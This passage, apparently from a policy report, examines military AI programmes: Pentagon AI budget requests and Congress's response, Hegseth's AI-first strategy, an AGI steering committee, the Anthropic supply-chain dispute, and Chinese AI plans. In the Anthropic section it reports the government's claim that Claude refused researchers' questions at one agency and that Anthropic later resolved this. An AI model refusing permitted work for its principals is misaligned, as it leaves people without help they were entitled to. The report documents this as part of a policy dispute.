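The most detailed explanation for the shortfall comes from a weak source, an unsigned article on the site Puresource News. It says the drones had persistent technical faults, cost too much, took too long to make and worked badly with existing command systems, and that the Pentagon never obtained adequate software for commanding large mixed swarms. It also says Replicator had no permanent office or budget line, so officials had to take money from other programmes. By its account, the Pentagon dissolved the initiative in late 2025 and moved its work into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. ExecutiveGov's *Trump’s FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* confirms that the Group replaced Replicator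 and puts the request for it at nearly $55 billion, over a hundred times what Replicator received in 2024.

### What went with delivery

The table treats the army and navy parts of Strategic Computing separately, because their results were so different.

| | User | Technology already working? | Lasting home? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | The army, in principle | No | No | Cancelled |
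| Navy planning software | Pacific Fleet headquarters | Partly | Yes, at the headquarters | Two working systems |
| Fifth Generation | No single user | No | An institute for about ten years | Computers built, few outside users |
| Project Maven | Analysts of drone video | Yes, in industry | Yes | In use and expanding |
| Replicator | Combat units | Drones yes, swarm software doubtful | No | Hundreds of systems, not thousands |

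Having a defined user seems to have helped. The navy software and the autonomous vehicle came from the same agency in the same decade, but only the navy software's developers worked beside the people who would use it. The army became the vehicle's intended customer almost by accident. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, but switched to land because the navy already had secret programmes. The comparison is imperfect, because planning was also an easier problem than vision for 1980s software.

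The case for starting with technology that already works is stronger. Maven's team and the vehicle's engineers both needed a computer to interpret camera images, and the main difference was that Maven's team had three more decades of progress to draw on, most of it made outside the Pentagon. Replicator's experience suggests this advantage is limited, because drones that work still have to be mass-produced.

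The evidence on permanent offices is the weakest. Maven had one and Replicator did not, but the Fifth Generation also had a stable office, ICOT, for a decade and still won few users. Maven's office may also have lasted because the software was useful, which would make its permanence a result of success rather than a cause.

Four programmes are too few to settle these questions, even if they all supported the same answer. This section covers them because much has been written about them, which favours large, public and controversial efforts over secret ones and quiet successes. Failure is also normal in this kind of research. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 per cent of DARPA's attempts fail, so the agency's failure to build a thinking machine in the 1980s is weak evidence about whether a state could do it now.

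The technology has changed even more. A single commercial model can now handle speech, text, images and planning, which is roughly the generic software that Kahn wanted and could not get. A defence ministry that buys or adapts such a model is in much the same position as Maven's team in 2017, and the failures of the 1980s are a poor guide to its chances. A ministry that tries to develop something nobody has built, such as AGI in the strict sense, faces Kahn's problem of scheduling inventions. It would have far better tools than he had, but these four cases do not show how much difference they would make.

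## United States: how much of the requested money has been granted

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, to build computing infrastructure for AI. The government would own most of this infrastructure. By 19 November 2026 Congress had provided none of the money. The request depends on a much larger bill that few people in Congress expect to pass.

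### The four lines of the request

The Pentagon's whole request for 2027 came to $1.45 trillion. About $1.1 trillion of that was discretionary money, which Congress provides through its annual spending bills. The other $350 billion was "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to provide through a separate law. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion of this second part under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", in four lines:

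| Line | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, and supplies and staff for both |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres, chips and running costs |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Demonstration projects under the Pentagon's AI strategy |

The demonstration projects would automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The Pentagon says only that the classified line would "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Its money would go into an account for "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", a title that is weak evidence that the line would fund software for planning or fighting rather than for training large models.

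The drone line is the largest of the four and the easiest to mistake for spending on general-purpose AI. All of it would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator. The Pentagon would spend $16.9 billion on uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles, $14.4 billion on protecting more than 250 sites from enemy drones, and $13.5 billion on logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. Another $4.3 billion would pay for personnel, exercises and upkeep.

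That leaves $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent of the line, for software that lets drones work together. Most of this is for control systems and interfaces. One item, "intent-based tasking", presumably means that a commander states an aim and the software works out the steps, which a language model might help with. But narrow AI may be enough for the rest of a swarm's work. Counting the whole drone line as general-purpose AI would make the request look more than twice as large.

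The Pentagon classes all $53.6 billion of the drone money as research and development, which adds to the confusion because it can also buy equipment with such money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said the Group would buy changing designs in small lots, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

### What the $46 billion would buy

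The case for counting the $46 billion as general-purpose is stronger, because the same chips can both run language models and sort satellite images. The figure is still an upper limit on general-purpose AI funding, since some of the capacity would go to narrow AI.

The Pentagon says its separate offices buy small, unconnected clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. It calls this inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable", and wants to replace the clusters with a single portfolio of three kinds of facility. The largest would be data centres built to withstand attack and approved for highly secret intelligence. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (2026) plans to build these at several sites at once and fill them with an "initial fleet" of GPUs and AI supercomputers. The other two kinds would be regional centres inside and outside the United States, some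 of them beside the headquarters that run military operations, and containers of computing equipment that troops could take into the field.

"Sovereign" is a slightly misleading name for this plan. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* takes it to mean computers that the government owns and controls, instead of commercial cloud services. Most of the plan fits that description, but the money would also pay for some facilities that contractors own and operate. The armed forces would also not be the only users. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* described the infrastructure as essential to AI across the whole federal government.

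The Pentagon comes closest to announcing its own frontier model when it says regional centres would "support a strategic training core", a phrase it does not define. This could equally mean a place to train a frontier model from scratch or a place to retrain commercial models on secret data, which takes far less computing power and is closer to what the Pentagon already does with its suppliers. The overview names no model, performance target or team to do the training. Its only other reference to making models is in the half-billion-dollar line for demonstration projects, which lists "models" among the things the Pentagon needs, along with data and talent.

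So the request does not commit the Pentagon to developing a frontier model, but the money would make it easier to decide to do so later. If half the money for the big data centres went on chips, that would be about $15 billion, five to six times the value of the chips needed for a 100-day training run the size of Grok 3's. Hardware would then no longer be the obvious obstacle, although a newer flagship model would probably need more chips than Grok 3, and the Pentagon would have to keep other users off the machines while it trained one.

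### Why the reported figures differ

Press reports have put the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request at $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. All three are correct. The Department of War divides the total among three budget lines, which belong to two organisations:

| Budget line | Organisation | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Major equipment ("AI Arsenal") | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion |
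| Sovereign AI infrastructure, procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | $4.2 billion |
| Operation and maintenance | DISA | $12.3 billion |
| **Total** | | **$46.0 billion** |

DISA runs the Pentagon's networks. The $4.2 billion is for equipment, and the $12.3 billion is for the supporting work and running costs that come with buying chips. The AI Arsenal is the new programme of secure data centres and supercomputers.

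Sources also differ in the names and totals they use. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's guide, applies "sovereign AI arsenal" to the full $46 billion, but in the budget's line items the AI Arsenal is only the $29.5 billion part. The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists $30.5 billion for its major equipment line, which combines the AI Arsenal with $1 billion for an unrelated investment fund. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* gives $12.4 billion for DISA's operations instead of $12.3 billion, probably because it includes the $85 million that the Pentagon wants for repairing DISA's buildings.

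A still larger figure, $58.5 billion, covers AI and the systems commanders use to share information and direct forces. According to MeriTalk, it includes the $46 billion, the Maven Smart System and a network for coordinating long-range fire. The extra $12.5 billion is therefore partly AI and partly ordinary military communications.

### A bill that bypasses the appropriators

The Pentagon wanted Congress to approve the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so reconciliation would let Republicans approve the money without Democratic support. They did this in 2025, when a reconciliation law provided about $152 billion for defence.

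In reconciliation, the armed services committees write the defence part of the bill, instead of the appropriations committees, which normally decide how much each programme gets. Congress also need not break the money down in as much detail. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) notes that the 2025 law came without the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line.

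The appropriators disliked the plan. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. In April Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the ordinary budget or in a supplemental request for war costs. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the outlook in the Senate was no better by June.

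The committees were partly defending their own authority, but they also had practical objections. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had asked for $43.4 billion of one-time money to start multi-year munitions contracts, which it called "at best, a contradiction in terms". It pointed out that the stopgap bills Congress passes when it misses its deadlines do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. It also found that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed.

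The last objection matters for AI infrastructure. Data centres take time to build, so slow spending is not necessarily a sign of failure. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave flexibility over timing as a reason for using reconciliation. But a data centre still has running costs and needs replacement chips after the one-time money has gone, so a programme like the AI Arsenal needs annual funding as much as a missile factory does.

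### What each chamber put in its bills

Neither chamber has passed a reconciliation bill containing the $350 billion. The annual defence bills are the other places where the AI money could have appeared:

| Bill | Stage reached | AI Arsenal | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| House authorisation | Passed by the House, 22 July | Nothing | $1.0 billion |
| Senate authorisation | Reported by committee, 15 June | Nothing | $1.0 billion |
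| House appropriation | Reported by committee, 26 June | Nothing | $1.0 billion |
| Senate appropriation | Committee draft, released 16 November | Not among the stated priorities | $3 billion added |

The first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service. The AI Arsenal figures are zero because the Pentagon asked for no discretionary money for it, and all three bills matched the discretionary request exactly. House appropriators also gave DISA all the discretionary money it had asked for, according to Federal Budget IQ, but the agency's $16.5 billion share, for AI infrastructure, was in the mandatory request.

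The Senate's authorisation bill takes a different approach to the shortage of computing power. The Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to produce a strategy and roadmap for private data centres on military bases. Companies would pay for much of the construction, but the Pentagon would have less control over the machines than under its own plan.

In November, Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into their annual bill, where it no longer depends on reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $40.6 billion for new multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome (a planned missile shield), $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $5 billion for drones and defences against them. These items seem to account for about $61 billion of the total. If all the rest went to AI infrastructure, it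 would get about $8 billion, less than a fifth of the amount requested for it. The committee gives no sign of intending this, and its list of priorities includes space, shipbuilding and alliances, but not AI infrastructure.

The committee cut shipbuilding and research accounts to make room for the transfer, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. The transfer left the drone programme with a small fraction of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon had sought for it in total. The Senate's authorisation bill would also withhold some of the Group's money, and some of the defence secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required.

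### The position in November 2026

The Senate's spending bill is a draft. When the committee released it on 16 November, its chair, Susan Collins, had not announced a meeting to debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*. Congress has not passed a full-year bill, so the government is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. The stopgap continues funding largely at the 2026 level, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, and the AI Arsenal had no funding in 2026.

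Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen". He said any smaller version would have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026) relayed these remarks from Breaking Defense on 19 November. His doubts are more telling than the appropriators' because reconciliation would have given his own committee more power over the money.

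According to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*, President Trump urged the Senate to move "IMMEDIATELY" on the package in the session after the November elections, with few working days left before the Democrats take the majority. Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat, sees no way to pass any defence reconciliation bill before the new Congress meets. Once the Republicans lose their majority, they can no longer pass one alone. The Pentagon would then have to seek its AI infrastructure money in an annual bill, where it would compete with ships and missiles for funding.

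### Measured against earlier budgets and private spending

Congress gave no money to the AI Arsenal or DISA's new procurement line in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The Office of the Secretary of Defense planned to spend $474 million on major equipment of every kind in 2025 and $2.1 billion, including reconciliation money, in 2026. The AI Arsenal alone would cost about 14 times the 2026 figure. For drones, the Pentagon asked for about 240 times the $225.9 million that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received in 2026.

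A comparison with all the AI funding that Congress enacted in those years would be more useful, but there is no agreed total. The armed services spread AI spending over many programmes, some of which do not mention AI in their titles. The often-cited $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in 2026 is the Pentagon's request, not the amount Congress granted.

The $46 billion request is about 6 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital goods in 2026. This comparison overstates the Pentagon's relative spending, because the companies' figure is for one year and the Pentagon describes its own as a multi-year investment. Spread evenly over four years, the request would come to $11.5 billion a year, which is about 1.6 per cent of the four companies' plans, or 9 per cent of what a project of the Manhattan Project's relative size would spend in its peak year. It would make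 the Pentagon an important owner of AI computers, but a much smaller one than the largest companies.

### Did the Pentagon expect to get the money?

There are good reasons to think the administration seriously wanted the money. Reconciliation had delivered defence funding only the year before officials wrote the request. They put the AI money alongside Golden Dome and munitions, which the administration clearly wants. Hurst told reporters that the Pentagon had put "a lot of high priority things" into the package, and that the package suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. The plan also addresses a real problem, because scattered clusters are poorly suited to running large models on secret data. It includes billions for running costs, which officials who wanted only a headline might have left out.

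The main reason for doubt is that the Pentagon requested none of the AI Arsenal's money in its ordinary budget. It requested $1 billion of discretionary money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $400 million for Golden Dome, so both would survive in some form if reconciliation failed. A few hundred million dollars could have protected the AI Arsenal too, by paying for work to start on a first site. The Pentagon also budgeted little for later years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense projects $1.2 billion of discretionary spending on its entire major equipment line from 2028 to 2031, less than a twentieth of what it wants for the AI Arsenal in 2027 alone. DISA could pay for upkeep from its own budget, but those projections leave no room for a second generation of chips on a scale close to the first.

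In April Breaking Defense called the use of reconciliation a gamble and the prospects for future bills dim, with elections coming that might give Democrats a chamber of Congress. Federal Budget IQ later warned that requesting money for a critical capability through reconciliation greatly increases the chance of getting little or nothing.

The way officials arranged the budget does not show that they wanted or expected a refusal. They may simply have been overconfident after their success in 2025. More likely, the Pentagon wanted the computers but was unwilling to give up anything else to get them. Mandatory money came on top of the ordinary budget, so asking for $46 billion of it did not require the armed services to give up any ships or aircraft. The request is therefore weak evidence of commitment. The 2028 budget will be a better test, because if reconciliation is no longer available,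 funding the AI Arsenal will mean giving up something else the Pentagon wants.

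## United States: what strategies, offices and contracts commit the Pentagon to

By November 2026 the Pentagon still had none of the $46 billion it wanted for AI computers, but a January strategy had given its offices deadlines, some as short as 30 days. Congress had ordered a committee of senior officers and officials to prepare for AGI, and several companies had agreed to supply their frontier models to the armed forces. The public parts of these commitments are almost entirely about using models that companies train.

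### The "AI-first" strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued the strategy on 9 January as a six-page memo from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first", wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", and concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. His main orders were:

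| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at least three projects to follow the strategy's seven leading ones | Each armed service, military command and defence agency | 8 February |
| Give the central AI office a catalogue of their data | The services and other components | 8 February |
| Appoint a senior person to bring AI into operations | Service chiefs and heads of commands | 8 February |
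| Submit plans for hiring AI staff | Every component | 10 March |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | The central AI office | 9 April |
| Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI | The under secretary for acquisition | 8 July |
| Give first demonstrations of the seven projects | Project leaders | 9 July |

The strategy is specific about tasks, offices and deadlines but vague about money. Hegseth cited the 2025 reconciliation law and a reserve of withheld budget funds as funding sources, but gave no amount for either. Project leaders report every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. These reports are internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell who has missed a deadline.

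Hegseth ordered the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest frontier models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. This makes the Pentagon a demanding customer, but it still gets the models after the public does and leaves their design to the companies. Hegseth also planned to draw on the companies' "hundreds of billions" of investment in computing power.

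Congress has set a slower timetable for testing. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). If the Pentagon keeps to both timetables, troops could use several generations of models before anyone assesses the first one by the standard method. A system with fewer than 500 users a year does not count as major, so a very capable model used only by a small unit might never need an assessment.

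### Buying, adapting or developing?

The strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show the rest of the Pentagon how quickly it can work. Hegseth described them briefly and did not say which models they would use, so the last column is partly inference.

| Project | Purpose | Likely involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Buying or adapting, much of it narrow AI |
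| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to striking targets | Adapting |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations | Adapting, if it uses general-purpose AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Adapting |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more "dynamic" | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million personnel access to commercial models | Buying |
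| Enterprise Agents | Automate office work | Adapting |

None of the seven descriptions mentions training a frontier model. The strategy and the later budget request both list "models" among the things to build up, but retrained commercial models would fit that description. The strategy has classified annexes, which could include a secret training programme. At least one of the seven was existing work, since GenAI.mil was already a month old when Hegseth included it.

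The central AI office does not appear to be preparing to train a frontier model. In 2025 it closed its technology directorate, which had been allocated more than $340 million for fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. Senior leaders and technical staff had also been leaving since the start of Trump's second term. An official told MeriTalk that the closure would make little difference because the other directorates had their own technical staff. Cameron Stanley, who took over the office in January 2026, previously led Project Maven and worked for Amazon Web Services, ExecutiveGov reports. That experience suits his task under the strategy, which is to get commercial technology into military use.

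### A committee to study AGI

The same defence act contains an explicit order about AGI. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff share the chair, and most of the other members are deputy heads of the armed services or under secretaries. They have to meet at least once every three months and work on six subjects:

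- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI
- the likely progress of technologies that could lead to AGI, such as frontier models, AI agents and chips modelled on the brain
- what adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to develop AGI
- how general-purpose AI would affect military networks and the commanders who use them
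- a strategy for adopting it, with limits on misuse, ways for people to override it, measurable goals and an estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure required
- the threat from adversaries' advanced AI, and how to counter it

The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ceases to exist on 31 December 2027.

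Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a very similar committee in July 2025. His bill, *S. 2604* (2025), had the same chairs and dates but named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The enacted law uses the term without defining it, so the committee could probably choose a definition that makes AGI seem either decades away or almost here.

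Rounds's bill would have had the committee consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees, which a government might use to help a company build something too risky for private investors. The enacted version calls only for broad resource requirements. It contains much more on human control than the bill and adds the quarterly meetings. Both versions call for a strategy for adopting advanced AI, but neither requires the Pentagon to develop any.

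It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time or whether the committee has met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of either by 30 June 2026. This is only weak evidence of delay, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee or its meetings. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a briefing on his plans within 60 days.

The committee might achieve little even if it keeps to its schedule. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and they note that Congress gave it no staff or budget. Its members already have demanding jobs and may pass the work to subordinates. Such a senior committee could still influence spending if its chairs took an interest, but the law commits the Pentagon to little more than a few meetings and a report.

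### The presidential orders and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 30 days to prioritise the cybersecurity of its information systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A national security memorandum three days later gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to review purchasing rules so that the department could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

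The September order on "super intelligence" required little of the Pentagon beyond the renaming. ExecutiveGov notes that the order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Michael is one of three vice chairs and Hegseth is a member, according to the charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, and most of its reported subjects are civilian, such as risks to banks, farming and the water supply. It would co-ordinate with the Pentagon, but the reported charter mentions no troops, military budget or system to build.

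The Force's recommendations could still affect the Pentagon's plans. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Force's report is due at about the same time as the steering committee's. Michael sits on both bodies and oversees the central AI office, so he would probably be among the first to know if the government decided to develop its own frontier model.

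### Contracts with the laboratories

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier laboratories awards with ceilings of $200 million each, but the amounts it has obligated are much harder to find. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, found only one contract with Anthropic on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database. It was a State Department contract worth $18,960. The Pentagon may have spent a good deal on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, under agreements the site does not show.

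Even the full $200 million ceiling would be small for these companies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and by May the figure had passed $47 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year, it would have provided about 1.4 per cent of revenue at the February rate and 0.4 per cent at the May rate. The four laboratory awards are also modest by the Pentagon's own standards, as their combined ceilings are slightly below the value of its $821 million order to Accenture.

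By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had widened its choice of suppliers, agreeing to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also mentions agreements with eight AI companies. Anthropic was not among them. Harris and Cho give no value for these agreements, which are therefore better evidence of which companies the Pentagon wants to work with than of how much it will pay them.

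### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

A company first trains a model on its own computers, usually for all its customers, and may then prepare a government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The company and the Pentagon agree on what the military may do with the model. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the model has to run on computers inside them. An official must then grant an "authorization to operate", a formal decision that the security risks of running the system are acceptable.

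The model is of limited use until it has access to military data, which the services have often kept to themselves. Hegseth's strategy lets the central AI office order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denies a request from the office has seven days to justify the denial to Michael. The strategy also treats slow authorisations as obstacles and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law.

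Updates go through much of this process again, which makes the 30-day rule ambitious. They also keep the Pentagon dependent on the supplier. The Pentagon can control who uses its copy of a model, but the company decides how to train the next one and may refuse to supply it. This dependence caused the Pentagon considerable trouble in 2026.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. The armed forces and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's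 opinion. Hegseth's demand that every AI contract allow "any lawful use" was incompatible with both prohibitions.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

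Hegseth relied on two different laws. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeal court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |
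| Practical effect | Hegseth cannot ban contractors from all business with Anthropic | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". The appeal court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and deferred to him on national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeal court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive. The court held that the law it was applying did not require one.

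The government mainly argues that commanders cannot depend on a tool that its maker may withhold or restrict. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. A refusal during a real operation could cost lives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that, in a democracy, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier's power to set conditions is a risk even if the supplier means no harm.

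Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an article about the interview. These limits would affect far more military work than the two prohibitions in the court's account. If Michael is right about them, the Pentagon's practical case is stronger than it appears from the court papers.

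Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. In its request for a new hearing, it says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials support the company. They point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before formally making it, and warn that companies will drop their safeguards if objecting to a military use can get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

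The government's argument about unreliability would apply to any supplier of large language models. Judge Neomi Rao, one of the two in the majority, called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that is true of every large language model, including those that replaced it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation, and that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of any supplier.

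The argument about usage limits is stronger because it applies to Anthropic but not to a company that accepts any lawful use. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their own military work. It does not justify a ban on business unrelated to the military, which is the part Lin struck down.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now. On 18 November the government opposed a request for a rehearing, which was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

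### How dependent is the Pentagon on its suppliers?

The dispute showed that the Pentagon could find other suppliers quickly but could not stop using Claude immediately. Some of Anthropic's products are evidently difficult to replace. About two months after the designation, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified work. But it gave itself six months to remove Claude, and CNBC reported that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said "Not for sort of war activities", which does not rule out other uses. He had earlier treated Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter for the whole government.

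The Pentagon also had little commercial leverage over Anthropic, because it provided perhaps 1 per cent of the company's revenue. This may help explain why Hegseth turned to a legal designation that could drive away Anthropic's other customers. Some defence contractors did stop using Claude, at least at first.

The Pentagon responded publicly to its dependence on AI suppliers by signing up more of them and insisting on broader contract terms. This costs far less than training its own frontier model, which could end the dependence. Two months after the break with Anthropic, it requested computing infrastructure that no supplier could switch off, but it would still need someone to supply the models.

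## China: doctrine, procurement and the question of a general AI programme

China's government has published plans for AI since 2017, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises for thousands of AI products. Official references to general AI are much rarer and appear in plans for science and the economy, while the PLA's published doctrine focuses on making decisions faster and striking more precisely. As far as outsiders can tell, the PLA gets general-purpose AI much as the Pentagon does, by using models that companies have already trained.

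### What the official texts promise

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI strategy on 20 July 2017. DigiChina, a Stanford project, translated it as *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). According to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*, the government wanted China to keep pace with the leading AI countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the industry's core output of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025. China could meet all of these targets without building AGI. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, an analysis from the time, pointed to the strategy's emphasis on "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian and military organisations, and expected the PLA to benefit from work on drone swarms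 and automated decisions.

China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since language models became popular and since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips. In the plan, the government undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That translation comes from *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion whose participants disagreed about what the phrase meant. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which already exists. One participant said the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and cited an article arguing that the 2017 strategy did not make AGI a goal.

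A second, less noticed reference is the promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" in an English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan*. "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the promise comes at the end of a paragraph on brain science, after new treatments for brain diseases, and has no deadline, budget or responsible office. The plan's paragraph on AI covers chips, basic software, algorithms and safety.

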